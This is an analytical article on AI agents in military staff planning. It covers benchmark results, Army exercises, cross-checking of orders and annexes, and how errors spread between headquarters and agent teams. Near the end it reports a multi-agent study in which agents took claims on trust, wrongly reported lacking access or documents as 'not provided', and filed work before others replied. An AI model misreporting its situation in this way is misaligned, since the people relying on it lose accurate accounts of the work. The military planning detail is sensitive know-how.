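Even when the mission analysis is right, a COA can fail because its parts don't fit together. The attack through the ford must meet many constraints at once. The battalion must reach the bridge by 5:30 a.m. over a 24-kilometer route, with enough fuel left to fight and enough artillery ammunition to support the attack. Two units can't use the same road at the same time, and drones can't fly where the artillery's shells will pass. Each unit needs one headquarters that can give it orders. Every target must be allowed under the rules of engagement, which state when soldiers may use force.

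Computer scientists call this a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the planner has to find a set of choices that satisfies every limit. It is hard because the limits depend on the same choices, so satisfying one can break another. Suppose rain slows every vehicle from 8 kilometers an hour to 6. The battalion now needs four hours instead of three, so it must leave at 1:30 and reaches the ford at 3:30. The engineers have to be there an hour earlier, and their drive now takes two hours, so they must leave at 12:30. But the commander doesn't decide whether to use the ford until 1:00. The staff can move the decision to midnight if the scouts set out by 10 p.m. If the division has reserved the airspace over the ford until 11, however, the scouts can't fly their drone, and the attack may need another route.

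### Twenty constraints at 95%

Suppose a COA has twenty independent constraints and an agent satisfies each one 95% of the time. The chance that all twenty hold is:

0.95^20 = 36%

The share of valid COAs is 60% with ten constraints and 13% with forty. For 90% to be valid with twenty constraints, the agent would have to satisfy each one about 99.5% of the time.

Real constraints are not independent. One wrong road speed can break five of them together, so more plans would be valid than these figures suggest. But meeting all the constraints is still much harder in practice than meeting most of them. In *PlanningBench* (2026), a set of planning tasks with checklists, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting met 92% of the checklist items but completed the whole checklist on only 63% of the tasks. The result would be similar, about 61%, if every task had six independent items and the model had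 a 92% chance of meeting each one.

### How the civilian benchmarks work

PlanBench tests models on small puzzles with exact rules. In Blocksworld, the best known of these, a hand moves blocks one at a time to turn a starting arrangement into a goal arrangement, using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The model writes out the whole list of actions. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains that a program called VAL can then simulate the list to check that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the last one reaches the goal. Other PlanBench puzzles involve delivering packages. Some versions replace the familiar words with misleading or meaningless ones, so that the model has to rely on the rules.

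TravelPlanner has the model write an itinerary and uses scripts to check it against eight kinds of commonsense constraint and five kinds of hard constraint, such as the traveler's budget. A plan passes only if it satisfies all of them. Natural Plan has three tasks. In calendar scheduling, the model finds a time when everyone is free. In meeting planning, it plans a route through a city to see friends who are each available at certain times. In trip planning, it orders the cities to visit, spending a set number of days in each and traveling between them only by direct flight.

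Early models did badly at this kind of work. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 puzzles in a later, harder test, and GPT-4.1 solved 20. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tested four older open models with up to 72 billion parameters. None solved any package-delivery puzzles, and the best solved 40% of the Blocksworld puzzles. In *TripTailor* (2025), a travel benchmark similar to TravelPlanner, GPT-4o produced passing plans for 21.5% of requests, even though the researchers had looked up the travel information for it.

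Some newer models can do far better. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran two recent models without planning software, three times on 50 problems per task.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| PlanBench: depots | 21% | 99% |
| PlanBench: logistics | 49% | 97% |
| PlanBench: Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 97% |
| PlanBench: disguised logistics | 7% | 98% |
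| Natural Plan: calendar scheduling | 83% | 93% |
| Natural Plan: meeting planning | 85% | 84% |
| Natural Plan: trip planning | 5% | 98% |

GPT-5.4's low scores are probably a poor measure of its ability. The smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the four PlanBench tasks, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4, so the difference may come from how much reasoning each model did at its default settings. GPT-5.4's 5% on trip planning is even stranger, because adding planning software did not raise it. This suggests a problem with how the model read the task or how the researchers graded it. The grader was a language model that compared each plan with a reference answer, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that such graders are brittle.

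*TriFlow* (2025) reports that a team of agents that could revise each itinerary up to eight times met every constraint in 91% of 180 TravelPlanner cases. The team satisfied all the commonsense constraints in 95.0% of cases and all the hard constraints in 96.1%. If the two kinds of failure were independent, 91.3% of itineraries would satisfy both sets, almost exactly the measured share. The pass rate fell from 97% on easy requests to 80% on hard requests.

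### Longer plans and larger problems

The commonly used PlanBench Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Sixteen steps is about the length of the 12-link chain from the depth of the ford to the scouts' departure, but the whole bridge plan is far larger.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses much larger problems, with 360 new puzzles in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. It checks every answer with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro, added in a 2026 revision, solved 245 puzzles (68%), GPT-5 solved 205, and the strongest conventional planning program solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per puzzle.

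Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 puzzles in Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats. It trailed the best conventional programs in Rovers and Transport, the two domains that most resemble staff work. In Rovers, which is about managing resources, it solved 16 puzzles, while the best conventional program solved 34. In Transport, it solved 30 and the best programs solved 33.

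Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for controlling elevators. With 99% accuracy per step and no corrections, the chance of completing that plan without an error would be about 1 in 35 million. The model must therefore have been far more accurate than that, or have corrected itself before it answered. One success is too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and elevator trips are repetitive. But this plan rules out the idea that language models inevitably lose track after a few dozen steps.

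Replacing every name with a random string lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's total from 245 to 231 and GPT-5's from 205 to 152. The rules were unchanged, so GPT-5 had relied quite heavily on the names' meanings. Performance might drop similarly when a staff's order uses unfamiliar code names for routes and phase lines.

### Search, state and unnoticed constraints

An invalid plan can come from three different failures, and the remedy depends on which one it was.

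In a search failure, the model knows the rules and the situation but doesn't find a combination of actions that works. *Search, Fail, Recover* attributes part of Blocksworld's difficulty to choices that make a later action impossible, which the model then has to undo. Models can sometimes avoid the search. Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro put every block on the table and then build the goal from scratch, which wastes moves but always works. A brigade rarely has such a method, because it can't start over after a mistake like sending its only bridging equipment to the wrong crossing.

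In a state-tracking failure, the model loses track of where things are or how much is left. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of trip planning for groups, found that missing transport within a city was by far the most common error that made a plan invalid. These itineraries put travelers in one place and then another with no journey between them. The military equivalent is a synchronization matrix that has the battalion south of the river at 4:00 and at the bridge at 4:15, with no movement scheduled in between.

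The model can also fail to notice a constraint. *TREK* (2026), another travel test, includes needs that the traveler implies but doesn't state. The best of 15 agents met all of these on only 46% of the tasks that had them, but passed every other kind of check at least 87% of the time. As a result, only 46% of its itineraries were fully workable, compared with 7% for the median agent. Weaker agents also failed on travel times within a day. Failure rates on that check ranged from 13% for the best agent to 94% for the worst. As models improve, meeting unstated needs therefore seems to be the last problem they solve, after they first get the arithmetic right.

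This ordering matters for planning because an operation order leaves a lot unstated. For example, it may not mention that the engineers and the battalion share a road. Mission analysis is supposed to identify such limits, and *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) therefore treats it as the stage that needs the most precision. In MA-Bench, the models missed more than a quarter of these unstated limits.

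A headquarters could find out why an agent's plans fail by changing what it gives the agent. If the plan becomes valid when the agent has a full list of constraints, the agent had missed one. If the agent succeeds only when software also gives it every unit's position after each move, it had lost track of where the units were. If it still fails with both, the problem is in searching for a plan that meets all the constraints, and a conventional planning program may help more than a better prompt.

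### What the military tests found

At the Army Research Laboratory, Goecks and Waytowich ran the best known early test, described in *COA-GPT* (2024). They asked GPT-4 Turbo to plan a mission in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which 16 units had to cross a river with four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. The model received the type and position of every unit on both sides and gave each friendly unit one command, which the unit followed until the end of the simulation. The researchers generated five courses of action for each version of the system and simulated each one ten times.

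COA-GPT produced its plans in seconds and on average scored higher than earlier AI systems that had trained on the game. After two rounds of human feedback, its best version scored 3.4% lower than a human expert. But its forces suffered more casualties than those of the other systems or the expert, who, unlike COA-GPT, could all issue new commands during the battle. The scores only partly reflected these casualties, because losing a unit subtracted 10 points and destroying an enemy unit added 10. Many of the tactics, such as splitting the force to attack both enemy artillery units, came from the human feedback. The enemy held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, and the inputs did not include fuel or ammunition. The test showed that a 2024 model could write orders a simulator could run, but not that those orders would satisfy a brigade's constraints.

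*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of situations but did not simulate the plans. The researchers gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Three language models graded each answer out of 10 for its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops, and the researchers converted the result to a score from 0 to 1. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.84. It scored lower in cities (0.80) than in open terrain (0.94), and lower when one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one (0.76) than when the sides were fairly equal (0.95). The three models small enough to run on a laptop averaged about 0.2.

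Claude Opus 4.6 also complied with the laws of war at 92% of the points where a legal constraint applied. If each of its plans had five such points, and compliance at each were independent of the others, about 66% of the plans would comply at all five. Models that identified more of the constraints also broke fewer, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because the model had not noticed the constraint. Turning on the models' reasoning modes raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, but raised tactical quality by only 0.02.

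One published answer shows how a plan can violate constraints that it states correctly. In the scenario, government troops hold a palace during a dust storm and must reopen a road past a building that is full of rebels and stands next to a crowded hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan listed the government's helicopters as grounded by the storm, but relied on a fake radio warning that they were about to attack. To protect the hospital, the plan barred tanks from firing at the building, but it had snipers shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' trucks. Some of those trucks stood in the courtyard that the building shared with the hospital. The plan also sent 150 infantrymen down the road and put the other 250 in sniper teams along it. That accounts for all 400 available men but leaves none to defend the palace.

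WARBENCH's scores are best used to compare conditions, not to predict success. A score of 0.84 means that a plan earned about 8.4 points out of 10, not that 84% of the plans would work. All three graders were also among the nine models tested, so each graded its own answers. Li and colleagues checked the graders against human experts on only 27 scenarios, and they checked legal judgments, not tactical ones.

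In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's commercial AIP platform to develop courses of action for a battalion. They trained its model further on military manuals and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. The tool showed promise on some scenarios, but it misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent answers and handled map graphics poorly. The abstract gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how common these problems were.

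Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, measured whether such a tool helps its user. The simulation company CAE built the tool, and Dstl, the British defense ministry's research laboratory, advised on the scenario. Ten CAE employees with no military experience protected a simulated site from intruders and other threats, with and without an assistant that suggested the next step. When 14 threats appeared in one session, participants investigated 84% of them on their own but only 67% with the assistant. They resolved about the same share either way, 42% on their own and 41% with the assistant. Eye tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, which may explain why they investigated fewer threats.

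Most of the assistant's suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, who did not measure their accuracy. But it placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where there was water, and told a user that more armed units were available when there was only one. A course of action that relies on a second armed unit fails however well it is timed. The small sample, the simple task and the participants' lack of military experience limit what the study can show about trained officers. The assistant also had no data on where units were, which would have hindered any planner.

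Some US officers came away from their own exercises skeptical of using AI to develop courses of action (COAs). Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* quotes Colonel Ryan Bell, a brigade commander in the 101st Airborne Division, who thinks language models are not good at developing COAs because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The officers who wrote for the Modern War Institute also gave AI a minor role in COA development, because they think it depends on imagination, a feel for terrain and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. These views are judgments rather than measurements, and text-only benchmarks like Blocksworld can't test them, but the AIP study's finding on graphics agrees with them.

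### What the civilian scores predict

Civilian benchmarks are most useful for ruling agents out. They share the main difficulty of a course of action, which is that one choice affects many constraints. If an agent can't schedule three meetings across a city, it is very unlikely to be able to schedule the movement of a battalion, engineers and scouts along one road. An agent that scores 97% on such a benchmark may well produce a workable movement table if the staff gives it the correct distances, speeds and limits.

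A high score predicts much less about the rest of the COA. The benchmarks fix the goal in advance, and most accept any plan that reaches it. The brigade has to seize the bridge quickly and intact, and the commander may have to balance speed against the risk of damage. The benchmarks also usually give the model all the facts it needs. WARBENCH gives some idea of how models perform without them. When Li and colleagues removed 40% of the information from a scenario, Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped from 0.84 to 0.74, and when they removed 60%, it dropped to 0.52. Replacing 40% of the information with contradictory reports lowered the score to 0.48. Models tended to pick one version and follow it, whereas a careful staff would have asked for more reconnaissance.

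A Blocksworld puzzle also has no opponent. The blocks stay where the plan puts them, whereas the enemy can shell the ford at 3:45. This changes which valid plan is best. A schedule in which the engineers finish just as the battalion arrives and one in which they finish 40 minutes earlier both satisfy every constraint. The benchmarks would score both as correct, but only the second can absorb a half-hour delay.

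The military tests don't fill this gap. The enemy in *COA-GPT* didn't adapt, and *WARBENCH* scored written plans that nobody carried out. Neither reports how many COAs satisfied every constraint, although the Air Force did assess whether plans were viable in its DASH experiments. The 36% therefore illustrates how errors compound across constraints and is not an estimate for any current agent.

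## Consistency across an order, its annexes and its matrices

Once the commander has chosen a course of action, the staff has to record it in several forms. The attack through the ford appears as prose in the base order, as instructions in the annexes, as a drawing on the map overlay and as cells in the synchronization matrix. The infantry, the gunners and the engineers may each work from a different product. If the products conflict, the attack can fail even if the commander approved a sound plan.

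### One phase line in four places

A phase line is a named line on the map that units use to report progress and coordinate. Suppose Phase Line Oak runs along the near bank at the ford, and Phase Line Elm lies a kilometer beyond the far bank. The battalion crosses Oak at 4:00 a.m., and from then on the artillery may fire only beyond Elm.

| Product | How Oak appears | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
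| Base order | A sentence: the battalion crosses Oak at 4:00 | Battalion commanders |
| Artillery annex | The line that triggers the shift of fire beyond Elm | Gunners |
| Map overlay | A drawn line with a label and coordinates | Units finding their way |
| Synchronization matrix | A cell in the battalion's row, under 4:00 | Staff officers following the attack |

If an agent swaps the two names in the artillery annex, the guns will not shift their fire until the battalion crosses Elm, and shells may land between the two lines while the battalion is moving there. The annex would still read well, and both lines exist, so someone reading only the annex would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

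The products are also hard to compare because they take different forms. A text search for "Oak" finds the sentence and the matrix cell, but it can't show whether the line on the overlay follows the river bank.

### The arithmetic of 600 entries

About 245 of the 300 determinations in the example brigade plan reach the order. Suppose 150 of these appear in four places each:

150 facts × 4 places = 600 entries

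If an agent has a 0.1% chance of getting each entry wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mismatch is:

1 − 0.999^600 = 45%

An order contains 0.6 wrong entries on average. At a 1% error rate, the average would be six, and nearly every order would contain a mismatch. To keep the chance of any mismatch below 5%, the agent could make no more than about one error in 11,700 entries.

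Copying errors add to errors in the plan itself. If each item has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 300 determinations are right is 74%, and the chance that all 300 determinations and all 600 entries are right is 41%.

The calculation assumes that the agent writes each entry directly from the staff's notes. If it writes the annexes from the base order instead, an error in that order spreads to every product, and no mismatch appears.

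### The 101st Airborne's three orders

The fullest public account of AI in order writing comes from the 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division. In April 2026, the brigade fought a mock war at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, against the center's opposing force. A Modern War Institute article by three captains on the brigade's staff describes how the brigade produced three complete operation orders in about 23 hours each.

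When the division's order arrived, a tool extracted the tasks, limits and deadlines, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. A second tool drafted the mission analysis for officers to correct. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defense for 20 minutes while the intelligence and artillery officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned a transcript of the discussion into a first draft of the whole order.

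The staff also used AI to draft timelines and synchronization products, which otherwise take a lot of work to keep aligned as the plan changes. The brigade's executive officer had a tool write questions to test the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery's part if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

The officers did not let AI develop courses of action, write the commander's intent or choose the decisive operation. AI also did not authorize fires, accept risk or sign orders. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, kept the tools within the staff, "where we could control it", according to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026).

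Wright (2026), in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, transcribes Bell's interview with reporters. Each staff section built its own bot, and the intelligence section's bot processed more than 25,000 drone reports in ten days. Bell says that the warning order took under half an hour, less than the captains' figure, and that the time saved let the staff war-game for a little over four hours on average. The brigade's order for the defense was ready 72 hours early. (Breaking Defense attributes that lead to the battalions' own orders.)

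The captains list four kinds of error that the tools made:

- wrong unit designations
- inverted phase lines
- invented names for control measures (the lines and areas that coordinate units on a map), which sounded plausible but did not exist in the original order
- time-distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes

Section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to assume the output had been checked. The captains warn that any one error could have led to friendly fire or a missed meeting between units if it had reached a battalion in a published order.

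This account is self-reported and gives no error rate. It doesn't include how many errors the section chiefs found, how many entries they checked or whether any errors got through. It describes the extraction of tasks as less error-prone than manual scanning, but gives no figures for either. No comparison brigade worked without AI, and the tools ran on an unclassified network with a good connection. The account is strong evidence that such errors occur in real orders and that alert officers can catch them, but it can't show how often either happens.

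### Tests of copying and long documents

Laboratory tests have measured how accurately models copy text, though not military orders. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models a source text and asked for an exact copy of one part. The best of three commercial models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, copied long random strings correctly 99.2% of the time, but contract clauses only 56% of the time. Some copies ran past the end of the passage. In others, the model replaced a correct word with a plausible one, much as the brigade's tools invented plausible control measures.

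These figures probably overstate the risk for a phase line's name, because a request could cover several clauses and one wrong line break counted as a failure. The other two commercial models were also small. But a 0.8% failure rate on random strings is eight times the 0.1% assumed in the example, so that assumption is not obviously pessimistic.

Contradictions in long texts seem to be rarer. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models write 2,000 stories, most with a target of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and used another model to look for contradictions. GPT-5 produced 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 0.52, and the worst commonly used open model, MiniMax-M1, produced 3.4. Most concerned facts or times, where errors would do the most harm in an order. The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to story length. For contradictions about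 places and clock times, the conflicting passages were typically about 30% of the story apart, so a reviewer who reads an order one annex at a time would miss many contradictions like these.

Fiction is an imperfect guide to orders because a storyteller can avoid contradictions by leaving details vague, while an order deliberately repeats exact times and places. Contradictions also don't always become more frequent as a text gets longer. *ConWriter* (2026), which describes a story-writing system that tracks the story's state to reduce contradictions, found that some models had fewer contradictions per word in longer stories.

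Readers are poor at finding contradictions. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 of them in 200 stories. Two professional novelists found 17%, and the automatic checker found 55%. The novelists earned a dollar per story and finished in two days, so careful officers would very likely do better, but a staff that has been awake for most of 23 hours may be too tired to check carefully.

Asking a model whether a whole document contradicts itself is not reliable enough either. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o, an older model, flagged 79% of the documents that contained a contradiction and 30% of those that didn't. If 45% of orders contained a mismatch and GPT-4o flagged orders at the same rates, 20% of the orders it didn't flag would contain one.

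### Many instructions at once

Mismatches may still occur even when a staff tells the agent to use the approved unit names, keep the annexes in line with the matrix, follow the five-paragraph format and so on. As with the constraints on a course of action, models that can follow each instruction often fail to follow all of them together.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts that met up to 12 requirements, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a banned letter. Software checked every answer. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met all the requirements less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. If failures were independent, an even chance of meeting all seven requirements would mean about a 91% chance of meeting each one.

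Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every requirement is close to the product of the chances of meeting each one. The pooled results don't fit this pattern. With eight requirements, the models met each one 41% of the time on average, which implies that they would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time. They met all eight 5.7% of the time, probably because the average mixes a few strong models with many weak ones. Planning the answer first did not help, and letting the model correct itself or try five times added only one or two to the number of requirements it could handle.

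As the number of requirements grew, models got worse mainly at meeting those they had to track throughout the text, such as a sentence count, while including a given word remained fairly easy. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarizes a 2025 test in which 20 models had to include between 10 and 500 keywords in a text. The strongest models' performance held steady at first and then declined more sharply. An agent may therefore find it easier to mention all 150 shared facts than to keep them consistent.

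In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) had seven mostly small models copy meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. A model could fail by losing its place, applying a rule wrongly or changing a word that no rule covered. Correct replacement fell to 50% at between 10 and 36 rules, depending on the model. In earlier data from GPT-4o mini, most of the apparent rule failures came from answers in which the model had lost its place. Skipping one cell in a synchronization matrix could likewise produce many apparent errors, because every later time in the row would shift into the wrong column.

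### How to check an order

The captains recommend a single source of truth, version control and a named validator for each type of product. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. A staff can turn that advice into a four-step procedure.

1. *Extract each shared fact.* For every entry, the agent records the value, the document and the exact location. It should work through one document at a time, because long forms can overwhelm a model. Kutomanov cites a test in which models had to fill in 369 fields from documents, and none produced a usable answer. Ordinary software can then confirm that each quoted value really appears at the recorded location.

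2. *Compare all copies.* Software converts times to one time zone and locations to one coordinate system, then lists every difference. It also lists missing entries and any name that is absent from the approved list, which would catch an invented control measure.

3. *Trace each fact to its source.* The source may be the division's order, a calculation or a decision by the commander. Officers shouldn't settle a difference by majority. If the commander moves the crossing from 4:00 to 3:30 and the staff updates only the matrix, the three copies that agree are the wrong ones. This step has to cover facts whose copies match, too, and somebody has to redo the calculations.

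4. *Regenerate the products from one record.* The staff corrects the fact in a central record, and software inserts the new value wherever it belongs. The agent writes the sentences around the values but does not retype them. This also avoids the damage that models can do when they edit the same document again and again. The staff then repeats the comparison, since the surrounding text may have changed.

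For Phase Line Oak, the record would hold the name, the coordinates, the crossing time, the source of each value, the officer responsible and the time of the last change. A separate check would have to establish whether the battalion can reach the line by 4:00.

The benefit depends on the share of mismatches the comparison catches. If it catches 95%, the chance that the example order still contains a mismatch falls from 45% to 3%. A reader who caught only 17%, as the novelists did, would lower that chance to 39%.

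### When every copy is wrong

Comparing the products would not reveal the wrong estimate of the enemy reserve, because it appears in all of them. Nor would it reveal a time-distance error like those at Fort Polk. If the night drive to the bridge takes three and a half hours but the agent calculates three, every product will list the battalion's attack at 5:30. The battalion will arrive at 6:00, half an hour after its artillery support was due.

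Perfect copying can't remove this risk. If each of the 150 shared facts has a 99% chance of being right when it enters the record, only 22% of orders will have all of them right. The other 78% will have at least one wrong fact, repeated consistently wherever it appears.

Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge*, measured consistency and correctness separately. A model wrote five workplace documents, such as repair tickets and chat threads, about each of ten fictional incidents. When it wrote each document without seeing the others, their agreement on names and components scored 0.65 out of 1. When it could see the earlier documents, agreement rose to 0.85, but fidelity to the original brief rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. The model had repeated details it had made up in earlier documents, which Flynt calls "consistent hallucination".

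Flynt's own system, in which ordinary software stores the facts and the model writes only the prose, scored above 0.99 on both measures. That result is less certain, because he measured its agreement with the central record but measured the other documents' agreement with each other. Ten incidents is also a very small sample. High fidelity to a record is useful only if the record is right, and in Flynt's simulation it was guaranteed to be right because the software had invented the facts.

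A single record also removes a useful check. When the operations and engineer sections each calculate the drive time to the bridge and get different answers, the mismatch between their annexes may reveal the mistake. If both sections take the time from the record, their annexes will match even if that time is wrong. The staff can keep this check by having two people calculate the most important values separately, from the map and the vehicles' actual speeds, before either result goes into the record.

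## Errors passed between headquarters

Any error that the brigade misses in its own checks goes out in its order, and the battalions then treat it as fact in their planning. How far the error spreads depends partly on when each headquarters starts work.

### Sequential, parallel and collaborative planning

In sequential planning, a headquarters waits for the finished order from above before it starts its own plan. The battalions at the bridge would spend the first 12 hours waiting, but they would never see a mistake that the brigade found and fixed in that time.

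Parallel planning gives up that protection to save time. An old staff guide, *Military Decision Making Process Brief*, requires warning orders after receipt of mission, after mission analysis and after COA approval. Suppose the brigade sends them at hours 1, 5 and 9. At hour 5 it reports that the ford is one meter deep and tells the mechanized battalion to prepare to cross there. By hour 9 the brigade has learned that the ford is two meters deep and has switched to the main road. The battalion has spent four hours planning for the ford and may have sent its companies a warning order of its own. The brigade's final order is right, but a fuel estimate or a company's route may still be based on the old depth because nobody thought to redo it.

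In collaborative planning, staffs at two or more echelons work on the same plan, for example in a shared document. A battalion engineer who knows the ford can correct the depth given in the plan before anyone relies on it. But an error that nobody notices reaches all the staffs at once.

In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025) argue that linear, hierarchical planning can't keep up with modern war, and that human planners and teams of AI agents should revise plans continuously. They expect this to reduce human planners' biases. Their argument is theoretical, and continuous revision would also give errors more chances to pass between staffs.

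### One division and its fifteen subordinates

Suppose a division has three brigades and each brigade has four battalions, so sixteen staffs each write an order. Each staff has a 20% chance of adding a serious error, independently of the others, and no staff corrects an error passed down from a higher headquarters.

All sixteen orders are sound: 0.8^16 = 3%

One division-brigade-battalion chain is sound: 0.8^3 = 51%

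Each battalion depends only on its own chain of command, so on average about six of the twelve have sound orders at every level of that chain. The effect of an error depends heavily on where it starts.

| Where the error starts | Staffs | Orders affected by each error | Average per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 1 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Brigade | 3 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Battalion | 12 | 1 | 2.4 |

An error in the division's order affects that order and the fifteen below it. Errors at division therefore do more damage on average than errors in all twelve battalion orders combined. Halving the division's error rate raises each battalion's chance of a sound chain from 51% to 58%. Halving the error rate in all twelve battalions has the same effect, but checkers would have to read twelve orders instead of one.

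A central checker can also review every order before it goes out. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyzes teams in which a checker catches a share d of all errors. If each of n staffs has an error rate of p, the chance that every order is sound becomes:

P(all sound) = (1 − p(1 − d))^n

If a checker catches half of all errors, all sixteen orders are sound 19% of the time, and a single chain is sound 73% of the time. The checker would have to catch 79% of errors for all sixteen to be sound half the time. In practice, subordinates also catch some errors, including when they explain the plan to their commander in confirmation briefs and backbriefs.

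### Four ways an error crosses between headquarters

The calculation treats every error as something a headquarters writes and its subordinates repeat. Orders can also go wrong in other ways, which need different checks.

| Mechanism | Example at the bridge | Would a comparison of orders reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an error | The division gives the ford's depth as one meter instead of two, and the brigade plans on it | No, because the orders agree |
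| Misreading a correct order | The division wants the bridge by 6:00, but the brigade plans to start its attack at 6:00 | Yes, if someone compares the brigade's order with the division's |
| Conflict between neighbors | Two brigades send vehicles down the same road at 2:30 | Only if someone compares the two brigades' orders with each other |
| Late or missing correction | The division moves the deadline to 5:00, but one battalion still has 6:00 | Only if the comparison uses the latest version |

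Neighboring units' orders can conflict even when each order is sound by itself. The example has three pairs of brigades and 18 pairs of battalions within the same brigade. If each of these 21 pairs has a 2% chance of a conflict, the chance of no conflicts is 0.98^21, or about 65%.

Corrections must travel down the same chain as the original order. Suppose each headquarters has a 90% chance of receiving a correction, changing its plan and passing the correction on. A given battalion then has an 81% chance of ending up with the right deadline, and the chance that all fifteen subordinates do is 21%. Human staffs already have this problem. An article by the U.S. Army reports that corps and divisions often move other control measures without moving the intelligence handover line, where responsibility for intelligence passes from one headquarters to another. This disrupts the handover and slows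 the operation.

### How agents treat messages from other agents

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that most closely resembles a set of separate headquarters. Each agent worked in a sealed workspace with its own files, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only by sending messages. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

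No agent in these runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they took statements about files and systems on trust. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to a resource, the others accepted this and stopped trying. A brigade's agent that behaved this way would copy the wrong depth from the division's order even if it could look up a newer survey.

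The runs also contain versions of the other three mechanisms. Agents that delegated work sometimes dropped or changed a limit, such as a maximum price. Some pairs of agents agreed on a fact in their messages but then filed contradictory records, while successful pairs confirmed the exact wording before filing. Lead agents often filed their work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Some also reported a document as "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it.

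Shekkizhar and colleagues identify which failures occur but not how often, and they relied partly on other agents to label the runs. Some of their agents also had competing interests, as buyers and sellers do, though 374 of the 488 scenarios were cooperative. Headquarters have advantages these teams lacked, including a common doctrine and liaison officers who can ask questions in person. But their staffs also work from separate files and take most reports from other headquarters on trust.

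Errors do not always grow when agents pass work to one another. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions in ten fields, with each agent revising the answers of those before it. In three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents removed many doubtful claims but also lost some correct information. They had the original question and could draw on general knowledge. General knowledge would not tell a battalion's agent where the division drew a phase line last night, so that agent would probably correct fewer errors.

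How an error is presented also affects whether it corrupts the final result. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), plainly stated falsehoods hardly ever did so in most settings, but falsehoods worded to suit the sender's role and hide their purpose did so far more often. An honest mistake in a division's order has some of the same advantages, because it arrives in the expected format from the expected sender.

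*From Spark to Fire* also found that errors did more harm when they entered at a central position, and that late corrections were harder to make stick. Detecting an error was not enough to contain it unless the system also isolated the error or undid the work based on it. In the model that the paper fits to its results, an error grows at first if:

β × ρ > δ

Here β is the rate at which agents adopt claims from each other, δ is the rate at which they correct them, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. For the example division, ρ is about 2.6 if messages pass up and down the chain of command, and 15 if all sixteen staffs message each other. Fully collaborative planning would therefore require a correction rate nearly six times as high to stop the same error. This comparison is biased against collaboration because it doesn't account for the extra readers who might spot the mistake.

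### How much the structure of a team matters

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organizing agents on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations, with up to nine models per set, and kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. In an *independent* team, members worked alone and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In a *centralized* team, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. In a *decentralized* team, members debated with each other. A *hybrid* team had both a central agent and direct links between members, so it most resembles brigades that answer to a division and also talk to their neighbors.

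| Structure | Tasks completed | Error amplification in the agents' logs |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
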